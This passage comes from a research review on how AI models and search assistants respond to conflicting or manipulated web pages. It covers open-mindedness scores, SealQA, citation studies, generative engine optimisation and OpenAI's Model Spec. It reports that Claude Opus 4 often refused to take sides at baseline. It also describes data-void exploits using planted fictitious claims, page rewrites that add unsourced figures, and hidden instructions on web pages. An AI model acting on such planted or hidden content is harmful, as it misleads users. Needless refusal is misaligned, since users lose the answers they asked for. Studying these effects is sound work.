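When given no arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It always supported removal after reading only arguments in favour, and opposed it 97.2% of the time after reading only arguments against. With three arguments in favour and one against, it supported removal 93.3% of the time, but with the ratio reversed, it opposed removal only 59.4% of the time. A lone argument for removal therefore moved the answers much more than a lone argument against.

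Triedman and Shmatikov combine such changes into an open-mindedness score:

score for an issue = 100 × sum of (weight × change in the share of "pro" answers × switch) ÷ 9

The switch is 1 if the model's most common answer differs from its baseline answer, and 0 otherwise. Balanced arguments have a weight of 3, clear and convincing ones 2, and one-sided ones 1. In the paper's example, a model goes from 67% "pro" to 14% after reading clear and convincing arguments against. This adds 2 × 0.53, or 1.06, to the sum and almost 12 points to the score. (The written definition would compare the shares of each condition's winning answer instead, so a complete reversal from 100% "pro" to 100% "con" would count as no change. The example is presumably the version they used.)

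The scores are easy to misread because a model could reach 100 only by abandoning its baseline answer under every condition, even when all the arguments supported that answer. A model that started at 100% "pro", switched completely whenever most of the arguments were against, and otherwise kept its answer would score only 33. Averaged over all 107 issues, the five models scored between 5.19 (Llama 3.1 405B) and 7.14 (Claude Opus 4). On the ten disputed issues, they scored between 5.67 (Grok 3 mini) and 10.58 (Grok 3). The scores also give a large weight to balanced arguments, which is questionable because a model that changes sides when the evidence is even may be unstable rather than open-minded.

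In 222 of the 575 combinations of model and issue (38.6%), at least 95% of the baseline answers took the same side. For example, all five models opposed school book bans and agreed that AI benefits society. A model can give the same answer every time simply because it has been shown nothing against it, so consistency doesn't necessarily mean resistance to arguments.

The tests with harmful health pages showed that a correct prior answer only partly protects a model from being misled. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), misleading documents also noticeably inflated the models' stated confidence, even when only part of the retrieved text was misleading.

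Claude Opus 4 often had no prior answer to change because it refused to take a side at baseline, including in 83.3% of its responses on gun control and 74.4% on reparations for slavery. These refusals disappeared once the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones. Opus may have treated the task as weighing the arguments rather than giving its own opinion, which would be a reasonable distinction. But a search assistant almost always has arguments in its input, so this reluctance to take sides would rarely affect its answers. The refusals may also have inflated Opus's score. On the ten disputed issues, which exclude the topics it mostly refused, its lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash was only 0.14 points, compared with 0.89 on the full set.

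### Instructions to follow the documents

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) studied pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they instruct the model to use the context or its prior knowledge. For example, both prompts might state that London is the capital of France and then ask for the capital. The right answer is London if the instruction is to use only the context, and Paris if it is to use prior knowledge.

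Because everything else is the same, differences in the model's activations should reflect the choice between context and memory. The researchers found a direction in a single layer that encodes this choice, and changing the activations along it could push a model towards either answer. The direction affects how much the model relies on its input as a whole, but doesn't determine which of several conflicting pages it follows. This suggests that an instruction to use only the documents could strengthen the effect of every page, whatever its style, so wording effects measured under such an instruction may be larger than in a system without one.

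### Wording beside these influences

Neither GroupQA nor *MILLSTONE* deliberately varied the style of the documents along with their number, so they do not directly compare wording with balance. GroupQA does give a rough sense of scale. Llama-3.1-70B changed 12.1% of its answers on the full question set but 62.9% when every document opposed its answer. Replacing distinct documents with paraphrases added 6.9 points, and order had an effect of about 3.5%. The effect of balance is probably much larger than the other two, although the difference of roughly 50 points overstates it, because the one-sided test counts an answer as changed if any number of documents up to ten changed it.

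For comparison, when models judged pairs of responses, a hedge in the correct one lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 5 points and Llama-3-8B's by about 30. These tests are too different to rank the effects exactly, but in stronger models, at least, most wording effects seem closer in size to the effects of order than to the effect of having every document take the same side.

Small effects can add up if all the pages on one side share a style. In the earlier example, suppose the six pages that deny a link between aspartame and cancer are cautious scientific ones, and hedging cuts the weight of each from 1 to 0.6. Their total falls to 3.6, so the four confident pages, with a total of 4, outweigh them. This pattern is plausible for health questions because scientists tend to hedge more than people selling a cure.

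The number of arguments isn't always decisive either. When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, all of its answers about the law's effects were negative. When it read one argument in favour for every three against, only 6.7% were negative. For eight of the nine models, a single opposing argument moved answers by more than 50 points on at least one issue. Some of these arguments may have been unusually persuasive, but they may also have supported the answer the model already tended to give. *MILLSTONE* didn't rewrite the arguments, so it can't separate these explanations or confirm Triedman and Shmatikov's suggestion that the models were responding to the authority of the sources.

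The wording of the question may have mattered too, despite the effort to keep it neutral. On six of the twelve most disputed issues, including binge-watching and fighting in hockey, Llama 3.1 8B's baseline was exactly 83.3% "pro". Each of six question templates was used 15 times, so this figure would result if five templates always produced "pro" and the sixth always produced the opposite answer. A labelling error may explain some cases, such as medical marijuana, where the average for all five models was also 83.3%, with little variation between them. But an error that affected every model can't easily explain Llama's figure on binge-watching, where Claude 3.5 Haiku never answered "pro".

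### Whether larger models resist evidence

Naphade reports that larger models change their answers less in response to documents. The measure is called plasticity:

plasticity = average of |P("yes" with all documents) − P("yes" with no documents)|

The reported plasticity values are 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.075 for DeepSeek-R1-8B, a tenfold difference, but they don't seem to follow the formula. They are very close to the changes in each model's average probability of "yes", which rose from 0.681 to 0.688 for Llama (0.007) and from 0.551 to 0.629 for DeepSeek (0.078). Changes in opposite directions cancel out in these averages. If documents raise the probability by 0.3 on one question and lower it by 0.3 on another, the difference between the averages is 0, but the plasticity is 0.3.

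A plasticity of 0.0074 is also hard to believe because Llama changed its answer on 12.1% of questions. Even if all the movement occurred on those questions, the probability would have moved by an average of only about 0.06 on each, so nearly all of those answers would have had to start very close to 50%.

The paper's own scaling curve gives quite different values. Naphade fitted it to ten Llama and Qwen models on 100 questions:

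plasticity = 0.180 × (billions of parameters)^−0.097

This is about 0.15 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.12 for one with 70 billion. The larger model's plasticity is therefore about a fifth lower, not ten times lower, and size accounts for less than half of the variation between the models. This also means that the documents probably affected Llama more than its reported plasticity implies, so tiny effects are a less likely explanation for why it named the most influential document only 26% of the time.

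Other studies don't support a general rule about size. In *MILLSTONE*, Grok 3 was nearly twice as open-minded as Grok 3 mini on the ten disputed issues, but GPT-4o scored lower than GPT-4o mini, and the two Llama models were almost equal. Cao and colleagues found no consistent trend with size across their three measures of robustness. Larger models sometimes did worse at keeping answers they had got right without documents, partly because they had more correct answers to lose. The larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models did accept fewer falsehoods in EoBench, but those falsehoods contradicted facts the models knew, and knowing more facts doesn't necessarily make a model's answer firmer when the evidence is divided.

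### Whether more reasoning helps

In GroupQA, asking for step-by-step reasoning changed the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point. But the prompt asked for the reasoning only after the answer, so the models may simply have produced reasons to support it. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that reason before answering.

*SealQA* is a better test of whether reasoning improves accuracy because each of its questions has a single verifiable answer, unlike many contested questions. It contains 254 factual questions that tend to produce conflicting or unhelpful search results. One asks for the most recent award that Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won together for their work on neural networks. Most results point to the 2018 Turing Award, but the correct answer is the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering.

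Pham and colleagues ran three OpenAI reasoning models at different levels of effort on Seal-0, the 111 hardest questions. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of correct answers.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| o4-mini | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| o3 | 13 | 19 | 16 |

More reasoning effort brought no reliable improvement. Pham and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning can amplify misleading material, but most of the differences between effort levels are only one to three questions, so they aren't good evidence of harm.

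Noisy results did clearly hurt one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. When the researchers pasted Google results into its prompt, its accuracy on all 254 questions fell from 22.4% to 11.0%. The loss was especially large on questions whose answers never change, where accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2%, presumably because the results displaced correct knowledge. GPT-5 improved from 37.8% to 63.8% with ChatGPT's built-in search. Better searching as well as better reasoning could explain the gain, and GPT-5 came out after the questions were public. GPT-4.1 answered just 48.0% correctly even when it received only the useful document, so conflicting results weren't the only difficulty.

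Scores on Seal-0 have risen since GPT-5 reached 43.2%. *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports scores from 45.5% to 53.4% for five large models, although it says that some of its scores differ greatly from those reported by other organisations. Kimi K2.5 has the highest score on LLM Stats' *Seal-0* leaderboard, at 57.4%. *Seer* (2026) raised the score of an agent with 397 billion parameters from 31.5% to 40.5% by adding separate models to guide its decisions. These systems differ in their training and search tools as well as in how much they reason, so the higher scores don't show that reasoning for longer would help a given model.

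People find these questions difficult too. Five graduate-level researchers averaged 38.8% on 50 questions sampled from the full set, with unlimited use of Google and 15 minutes per question. When they were given five links for each question, one with the correct answer and four with conflicting or misleading information, their average rose to only 50.4%.

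## Which pages are cited, and what the summary keeps

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the documents and the model answered in a word or two. A deployed search system selects its own pages and usually writes several sentences with links, so a page can affect the answer in more than one way.

### Retrieved, cited, used or adopted

Studies of live systems often treat four outcomes as one: retrieving a page, citing it with a link, using its content in the answer, and adopting its position. Suppose someone asks whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and the system retrieves a blog post that calls the sweetener a poison. The answer could leave the post out, link to it as an example of a common mistake, repeat one of its figures without a link, or conclude that aspartame is dangerous. Counting links would not show whether the answer accepted or rejected the post's argument.

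Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, collected 504 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro to questions about fictitious claims that the researchers had published themselves. In 144 answers the model used a page's content and linked to it, in 5 it used the content without a link, and in 7 it listed the link without using the content. In this test, links were a good indication of which pages the models had used, but the web had almost nothing else on these topics. When more sources are available, an answer may take a whole argument from one cited page and a single date from another. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface* (2026) therefore sorts 160,860 citations into nominal, general and deep, according to how much of the source the answer uses. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Keywords*,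 have a language model score how prominently an answer credits a page and, separately, how much the page dominates the answer. Adding references to an article raised the dominance score nearly three times as much as the prominence score.

ChatGPT cites far fewer pages than it retrieves. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 80 questions from the Search Arena conversations, 20 times each. GPT-5.5 in its Instant mode retrieved about 23 main results per answer and cited 6.5 pages, counting supporting pages attached to a reference. On a smaller set of questions, GPT-5.4 in its Thinking mode ran almost 12 queries per answer and retrieved about 74 main results, but cited only 7.8 pages.

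The pages also change from one run to the next. For GPT-5.5, 44.5% of the pages that turned up for a question appeared in only one of the 20 runs, and 7.7% appeared in at least 14. Someone who edits a page, asks ChatGPT the question once and finds a new citation therefore has little evidence that the edit caused it. When the question was in Chinese, GPT-5.5 searched only in English in 69.6% of runs. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure the stance of the pages, but if Chinese and English sources treat a question differently, the search language could affect the answer before any page's wording does.

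### Generative engine optimisation

Much of the research on citations began with publishers who wanted more of them. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, introduced the term "generative engine optimisation" for changing a page to make it more visible in answers that models write from search results. For each test question they took the top five Google results, had a language model edit one of them, and had GPT-3.5 write a cited answer from all five. Their simplest measure of visibility was:

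share of the answer = (words in sentences that cite the page) ÷ (words in the whole answer)

A sentence that cites two pages counts half towards each. The main results use a version that gives more weight to earlier sentences.

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested most of the same edits with newer models, but measured the order in which an answer cites its sources instead. Its six kinds of task include 142 debate questions with text from both sides, so it is one of the few citation studies to cover contested questions. The table shows its debate results for GPT-4o-mini beside the earlier results. A positive figure in the last column means that the answer cited the page earlier.

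| Change | Share of the answer, Aggarwal and colleagues (%) | Places gained on debate questions, Puerto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 0 |
| Quotations added | 27.2 | −0.19 |
| Statistics added | 25.2 | −0.80 |
| More fluent prose | 24.7 | 0.32 |
| References added | 24.6 | −0.15 |
| Technical terms | 22.7 | −0.05 |
| Simpler language | 22.0 | 0.04 |
| Authoritative tone | 21.3 | 0.01 |
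| Unusual words | 20.5 | −0.08 |
| Keywords from the question | 17.7 | Not tested |
| Page placed first in the input | Not tested | 1.54 |

In the earlier study, adding quotations raised a page's share of the answer by 41%, and adding statistics raised it by 31%. Quotations also helped in a test on Perplexity. Aggarwal and colleagues list an authoritative tone among their high-performing methods, but in the text they report no significant improvement from it.

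The most successful edits changed content as well as wording. In one example printed in the paper, the rewriting model inserted "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" into a page about robots and work, with no source for the figure. This is a new factual claim, although Aggarwal and colleagues describe their examples as adding no substantial new information. An answer that repeats the claim will spend more words on the page. A larger share of the words doesn't imply agreement, since an answer could rebut a page at length.

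In *C-SEO Bench*, none of the edits produced a significant gain on debate questions or on either of the other question-answering tasks. The only three significant gains were in product recommendation. Adding statistics seems to have done harm on debate questions, where the average drop was 0.80 places over 142 questions, more than five times its standard error. The benchmark tested only for significant improvements, so it couldn't flag this loss. The drop was almost the same with Claude 3.5 Haiku, at 0.85 places.

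Puerto and colleagues attribute the conflict with *GEO* to the different measures, noting that the edited pages in *GEO* score lower when earlier sentences count for more. However, the adjusted score for adding statistics is still 25.2, well above the 19.3 for an unedited page. The different models, rewriting and source texts probably matter too. Adding statistics was associated with more words about a page in *GEO* and a later citation in Puerto and colleagues' study, but neither result shows whether the answer took the page's side.

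Moving a page to the top of the input had a much larger effect than any edit. Part of this effect may come from the order itself, because a model that goes through its sources in order will cite the first one first even if another influences its answer more.

### Why comparisons between live pages mislead

Observational studies use citations from working search systems, so they avoid artificial edits. But they must account for confounding, in which a third factor affects both a page's features and its citations, making the two correlated.

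In an invented example, a health agency has 100 pages that receive 10 citations each, and 80 of them use cautious wording. A blog has 100 pages that receive one citation each, and 20 of them use cautious wording. Caution makes no difference within either site. Across both sites, however, cautious pages average 8.2 citations and the others 2.8, because most cautious pages belong to the agency. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data disappears or reverses within each group.

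*What Drives AI Citations* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) found the same pattern in 90 days of answers to commercial questions. In the larger of its two collections, on home internet in the US, pages with an FAQ block had 18.1% more citations than pages without one. When only pages of the same website were compared, those with the block had 3.4% fewer citations, and the difference was no longer significant. The most-cited quarter of websites had FAQ blocks on 43% of their pages, and the least-cited quarter on 23%.

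Moore and Dunne (2026), in *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models*, report a similar problem with page speed in about two million citations. Faster pages appeared to receive fewer citations, because the big brands that models cite most often have slower pages than average. The association largely disappeared when they compared pages from the same website. Both work for Discovered Labs, whose benchmarking platform collected the data.

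In both studies, pages that matched users' questions more closely were cited more. Chen and Koudas found that, among pages on the same website, a one standard deviation increase in similarity between a page's best-matching paragraph and the questions was associated with 15.5% more citations. This fits the ConflictingQA finding that relevance edits helped more than style edits. Moore and Dunne report that most of the variation in citations lies between websites, whereas Chen and Koudas found only 13% of it there. The studies sampled pages differently, which may explain part of the gap. Neither study measured hedging or tone.

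### The October 2026 table of page features

Guerra and colleagues did measure tone. They examined which pages ChatGPT retrieved and cited for questions from BrowseComp, a set of hard factual questions that require searching the web. They used a model to record which of 15 features each page had. The table gives odds ratios for eight of these features, with the others held equal. The citation column covers only pages that ChatGPT had retrieved.

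| Feature of the page | Retrieval | Citation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate technical terms | 2.26 | 1.71 |
| Statistics | 2.11 | 1.17 |
| References in the text | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| Summary near the top | 1.00 (not significant) | 1.32 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.91 (not significant) | 0.75 |
| Quotation from an expert | 0.87 | 0.89 (not significant) |
| Plain-language explanations | 0.94 (not significant) | 0.53 |
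| Fluent prose | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Statistics and authoritative tone are both modestly associated with citation. ChatGPT cited about 2.4% of the pages in the citation analysis. From that rate, an odds ratio of 1.17 would raise the figure to 2.8%, and one of 0.75 would lower it to 1.8%. With p-values of 0.019 and 0.023, neither result would remain significant after a simple correction for testing 15 features. The association between statistics and retrieval is much stronger.

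The questions could account for much of the pattern. One is a request for a football match with a certain number of yellow cards and substitutions, so a page that answers it is bound to contain numbers. The definition of an authoritative tone includes phrases such as "you should" and "it is important to", which are common in advice but rare in match reports. The analysis also didn't compare pages within the same website, so it is weak evidence that an authoritative tone makes ChatGPT less likely to cite a page, and even weaker evidence of such an effect for questions about health or politics.

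Guerra and colleagues then tested five of the features in an experiment: technical terms, statistics, references, an early summary and safety guidance. Of the 56 pages on fictitious topics, 46 had all five and 10 had none. The features made no detectable difference to whether the models used, cited or listed a page. The results rule out a doubling of the odds, but not a smaller effect. The outcome depended far more on how established and easy to find the website was.

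### How far retrieval decides the citations

Chen and Koudas asked the models their questions again through APIs that show which pages a search returned. GPT-5.4 nano, the model behind their ChatGPT data, consulted 26 pages per question and cited 3. All 22,315 pages it cited came from its own searches. It cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of its search results, but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th.

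How often and how high the search returned a page explained 32% of the within-website variation in citations, while all 14 page features together explained 2.8%. This comparison understates the importance of a page's text, because the text helps determine whether the search returns the page. Retrieval is also almost part of the outcome, since the model can't cite a page that the search didn't return. The 14 features covered matching, layout, page age and similar properties, so the 2.8% doesn't estimate the effect of wording in general.

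Highly ranked sources also appear earlier in the model's input. To separate the effects of rank and position, Chen and Koudas showed the models eight real sources in eight different orders. ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model cited it in 57% to 59% of answers wherever it appeared. So part of the advantage of a high rank in ChatGPT comes from appearing earlier in the input.

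Answers also contain claims that no cited page supports. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the question hadn't named, none of the pages it cited named that brand either. The equivalent on a contested question would be an argument that came from the model's training but appeared beside links to pages that don't mention it. These questions were all commercial, so the rate for contested questions could be quite different.

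### Evidence that a model fetches but doesn't use

A model may retrieve the right page without reading it. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested 225 facts that had changed since the models' training. In one example, GPT-5.6 Luna had to check whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had replaced him. It ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and wrongly confirmed the claim, citing PayPal's own website.

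When Luna searched with its normal tool, it opened no page 53.6% of the time and relied on the short snippets in the results. It was still right on 93.5% of the plain questions, so snippets are often sufficient. To compare models, the researchers gave Luna and six configurations of open models the same saved search results.

| What the model did | Outdated answers (%) | Citations that contradict the answer (%) |
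|---|---|---|
| Opened no page | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Opened a page but didn't cite it | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Opened a page and cited it | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The models chose when to open a page, so these differences could partly reflect which questions were easier for them. In a further test, which gives better evidence of a cause, Gemma-4-31B accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the right page among the results, and none when the same page was already in its prompt.

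Models sometimes still failed with the page in the prompt. Walters and colleagues gave three open models a statement naming a footballer's old club, followed by the player's current Wikipedia page, and estimated which club each layer ranked higher. In the failed cases, two models ranked the new club higher in some upper layers, but the old club overtook it near the end. In Gemma-4-31B, the old club stayed ahead throughout. The page somewhat influenced all three models, but not enough to displace the old answer. The old club was in both the prompt and the models' training data, so the test can't separate their effects.

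Unlike most contested questions, these facts have one current answer. But relying on snippets could be at least as harmful when pages disagree, since a snippet can easily leave out a caveat like the one in the Reuters story on aspartame. Jiang and colleagues found that pages with longer snippets were cited more often. About 17% of the snippets from pages that GPT-5.5 cited had at least 500 characters, compared with 2% of those from pages it didn't cite. This may be because long snippets contain usable evidence, or because certain kinds of source tend to have them.

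A search answer may cite a page but use little of its content. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) split search answers into single factual statements and had a model judge whether any passage in each cited source supported them. In Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, support from forum and social media pages was 22 percentage points below the average for the sources cited in the same answer. Support from sources with a negative tone was 14 points below that average. This could matter for health questions, because a page that warns of harm usually sounds more negative than one that reassures.

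Short sources also appeared to contribute less, but much of this difference came from the method. It scored each source by its best-matching passage, which favors long pages because they have more passages that could match. When the researchers averaged over a source's passages instead, most of the difference disappeared. If the forum posts were short, this could also explain part of their result.

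### What happens to hedges

*Answer Bubbles* also compares the language three systems use in responding to 11,000 real Google queries: GPT-4o-mini without search, the same model with search, and Google's AI Overviews. The first two rows of the table give the average percentage of words in each category.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini with search | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative words, such as "perhaps" | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
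| Words of certainty, such as "always" | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Average length in words | 87 | 140 | 83 |

Tentative words were 40% less frequent with search and 60% less frequent in AI Overviews, while words of certainty were 30% and 50% less frequent. The balance therefore shifted only moderately towards confidence, although Huang and colleagues conclude that search removes hedges while preserving expressions of confidence.

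The answers with search were also much longer. Multiplying average length by average frequency gives about 2.2 tentative words per answer without search and 2.1 with it. With search, GPT-4o-mini apparently used about as many hedges but added more unhedged text around them. AI Overviews had only about 0.8 tentative words per answer, but they come from a different model and appeared for only 58% of the queries, so search may not be the cause of the lower count.

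This comparison doesn't measure whether the summary keeps the sources' hedges, because its baseline is a model answering from memory. A model that has just found the answer on a web page has good reason to hedge less. To detect lost hedges, researchers would have to compare each claim in the answer with the same claim in its source. In *Answer Bubbles*, both search systems drew more on sources with more words of certainty and less on highly subjective ones. Hedged material might therefore drop out when the model selects what to use, before it rewrites anything. The pattern could also reflect the kinds of source, since encyclopaedias and forum posts differ in much more than hedging.

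Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models, including ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the original texts to check whether the summaries drew broader conclusions. Most of the models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

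A summary can overgeneralise a claim even if it keeps tentative words like "may". For example, a study might find that French adults who consumed more sweeteners had a slightly higher rate of cancer. A summary that reads "sweeteners are associated with a higher cancer risk" still avoids claiming that sweeteners cause cancer, but it extends the finding to everyone and drops the word "slightly". Counting tentative words would miss both changes.

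People overgeneralise too, though less often. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in human ones. If 20% of the human summaries had contained one, that ratio would imply about 55% of the models' summaries, which is less than three times as many. The models date from 2025 or earlier and summarised one text at a time, so the rates may not apply to current search systems.

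A search system can also add a caution that its source lacks. Of the 149 answers that used or cited the fictitious claims published by Guerra and colleagues, 40 included a warning or expressed some doubt. Warnings were more common when the user sounded sceptical (18 of 44 such answers) than when the question was neutral (8 of 50).

### Whether disagreement survives

On a question of opinion, a summary can keep every hedge and still misrepresent the pages if it leaves out one side. Chowdhury, Hristidis and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Subjective Opinions and Justifications of LLMs and Web Search Engines*, compared the two kinds of system on 544 questions, such as "Does the US healthcare system need a complete reform?" They collected up to 100 results per question from Google and from Bing, and had a language model label each page. They then calculated a score for each question and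 system:

stance score = (supporting − opposing) ÷ (supporting + neutral + opposing)

If 60 pages support reform, 25 oppose it and 15 are neutral, the score is (60 − 25) ÷ 100, or 0.35. The scores for the chatbots, GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, came from ten versions of each question, five of them negated.

| Pair of systems | Correlation on debate questions | Correlation on survey questions |
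|---|---|---|
| Google and Bing | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| A search engine and a chatbot | 0.34 to 0.40 | 0.41 to 0.47 |
| The two chatbots | about 0.75 | about 0.75 |

The two chatbots agreed with each other much more than with the search results. However, they answered without any documents, so the study can't show that a search assistant ignores the balance of the pages it retrieves.

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that the chatbots often give more balanced answers than the web, but the scoring may exaggerate this. "Support" counts as +1 for a normal question and −1 for a negated one, so a model that always answered "support" would score 0 and look neutral. On more than a third of the debate questions, GPT-4.1 nano's most common answer was "support" both before and after the question was negated. Such errors would also weaken its correlation with the search engines.

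The web pages and chatbots differed in their reasons as well as their stances. The pages mixed factual arguments with practical and moral ones, while the chatbots argued almost entirely from facts and logic. Search results on healthcare reform, for example, would probably include the argument that care is a right, which a chatbot might leave out in favour of costs and outcomes. A chatbot connected to search might keep the moral argument if its sources included it. To test this, researchers would have to give the chatbots the retrieved pages and compare the arguments in their summaries with those in the pages.

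## What weight wording should have, and how systems can handle disagreement

Whether a model is wrong to change its answer when only the wording of a page changes depends on an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. A writer can change a page's style without changing the evidence behind it.
2. Anything a writer can change in this way carries no information about whether the claim is true.
3. Something that carries no information about the truth shouldn't move an answer.

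If all three premises hold, style should have no weight.

The first premise is largely true of tone and polish. A journalist can make a paragraph about the French aspartame study livelier without doing any new research. The premise is less clearly true of hedges, because removing a hedge changes the claim as well as the style.

The second premise is the weak one. Anyone can hold a match under a thermometer without warming the room, and thermometers are still informative, because people rarely do this. What matters is how often a feature accompanies true claims and how often it accompanies false ones:

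likelihood ratio = P(feature, if the claim is true) ÷ P(feature, if the claim is false)

A ratio of 1 means the feature carries no information, and a ratio of 3 triples the odds that the claim is true. Suppose 60% of pages that make a true claim about a sweetener cite a real study, compared with 20% of pages that make a false one (invented figures). Citing a real study then has a ratio of 3, even though any writer could have added the citation.

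Accurate hedges and honest attribution are informative too. A model that ignored the word "suggest" in Inserm's press release on the French study would take the finding to be stronger than it is. A reader who never sees the phrase "according to the International Sweeteners Association" may not realize whose interest the sentence might serve.

All of these features lose value once writers imitate them. In the invented example, 80% of the false pages have no reference. If half of those add a fake one, 60% of all false pages have references and the ratio falls to 1. A hedge is uninformative when a supplement seller writes "may help prevent cancer" for legal protection, and so is an attribution to an unnamed "verified source".

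A system can recover much of the lost information by looking up a cited study, comparing a hedge with the study's design, or confirming from the web address that a statement comes from the FDA. After the check, the style hardly matters because the model has better evidence. A reference that the system cannot trace to a source should count against the page.

The third premise seems right, but some informative features may still deserve less weight than their likelihood ratios suggest. One reader who trusts pages with references has little effect on publishers, but a search system that does the same for millions of users gives every publisher a reason to add references, real or not. If models give less weight to cautious pages, careful writers lose readers for being accurate, and some will stop hedging.

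The right weight therefore depends on the feature. Tone, polish and a sentence that repeats the question should have almost no effect on a model's answer. A hedge should reduce a page's support for a claim by about as much as the writer's evidence falls short of establishing it. References and attributions should get only a little weight until they are checked, and then as much as the check justifies.

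### What the answer is for

How a model should treat these features also depends on the purpose of its answers. Developers could try to make it judge pages as people do, follow the evidence, or describe the disagreement and leave the judgement to the reader, but these aims often conflict.

An advantage of matching human judgement is that a model is unlikely to surprise its users if it relies on the pages they would trust. People also have long experience of telling good sources from bad. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Do Metadata and Appearance of the Retrieved Webpages Affect LLM's Reasoning*, start from the observation that people consider more than a page's text when web pages conflict.

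But people make mistakes that a model shouldn't copy. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, asked annotators to rate the credibility of websites that disagreed about factual claims. The annotators rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral. The researchers compared the ratings with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets, and found that annotators had trusted 69.8% of a set of misleading sources. Media Bias/Fact Check can be wrong too, but a gap this large makes human ratings a doubtful target for training.

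Following the evidence is the obvious aim for a question such as whether aspartame causes cancer, where some answers are more accurate than others. But a model must recognise good evidence to do this, and the tests with track records showed that some models identify the more reliable source and then don't act on it. This aim also gives little guidance on questions of opinion.

Another objection is that models shouldn't choose trusted sources for their users at all. Few companies build the leading models, so a mistaken preference for one outlet would affect a great many answers. An outlet that a model discounts might have no practical way to appeal. People also disagree about which institutions deserve trust, partly for political reasons.

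A search assistant has no neutral default, which weakens this objection. The search engine has already ranked the pages, and the system has already picked a passage from each. Giving every remaining page equal weight would favour whichever side publishes the most pages. The objection is still a good reason for the model to be open about how it weighs sources. It can name the sources it relied on, explain why it discounted others, and let the user overrule it.

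Leaving the judgement to readers respects their right to decide, and it suits questions of value. On factual questions, it can create a false balance in which one weak study appears equal to twenty good ones. It also leaves readers with work they hoped to avoid by asking, and they may not do it well. Ge and colleagues gave four language-technology researchers conflicting pages on a sample of 20 claims, and the researchers were right about half the time, often answering "unsure". Background information on the sources made almost no difference, though a test this small could easily miss a real benefit.

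For most contested questions, a mixture of aims seems better than any single one. The model should follow the evidence where evidence can help, and leave the reader to decide how much risk is acceptable or which values matter more.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's published rules contain a similar mixture. On October 29, 2026, the company revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, and organises the guidance around five values.

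Two of these values apply directly to contested questions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty as including truthfulness about the model's uncertainty, and human agency as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". Honesty supports keeping a source's hedges, and human agency supports giving readers the reasons behind an answer.

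*OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that objectivity remains a fairly strong default for OpenAI's models. Users and developers can explicitly request a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one based on a guess about what the user would prefer. Someone who asks "Why does aspartame cause cancer?" has not requested a one-sided answer under this rule, so the drop in accuracy that misleading questions caused in the health experiments would count as a failure by OpenAI's own standard.

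The Spec also warns against paternalism. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The same passage allows the model to raise relevant information and overlooked consequences, so a model could point out that a page on sweeteners comes from an industry group. It would be harder to justify silently dropping the page because the model thinks the user shouldn't believe it.

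Under these rules, "objective" could mean equal space for each side or space in proportion to the evidence, and the two would produce quite different answers on aspartame. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. He also reports that the Spec's list of risks now includes manipulation by third parties. A web page with hidden instructions for the model is a clear case, but a rumour rewritten as a research paper is less obvious because it contains claims but no instructions.

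Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's equivalent of the Model Spec, with the Model Spec's principles and rules. Rules are easier to test. For example, anyone can check whether a model took a side without being asked. Good character might help more when a page is misleading in a way that no rule covers.

Published rules are also only evidence of what a developer intends. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

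### Matching the response to the disagreement

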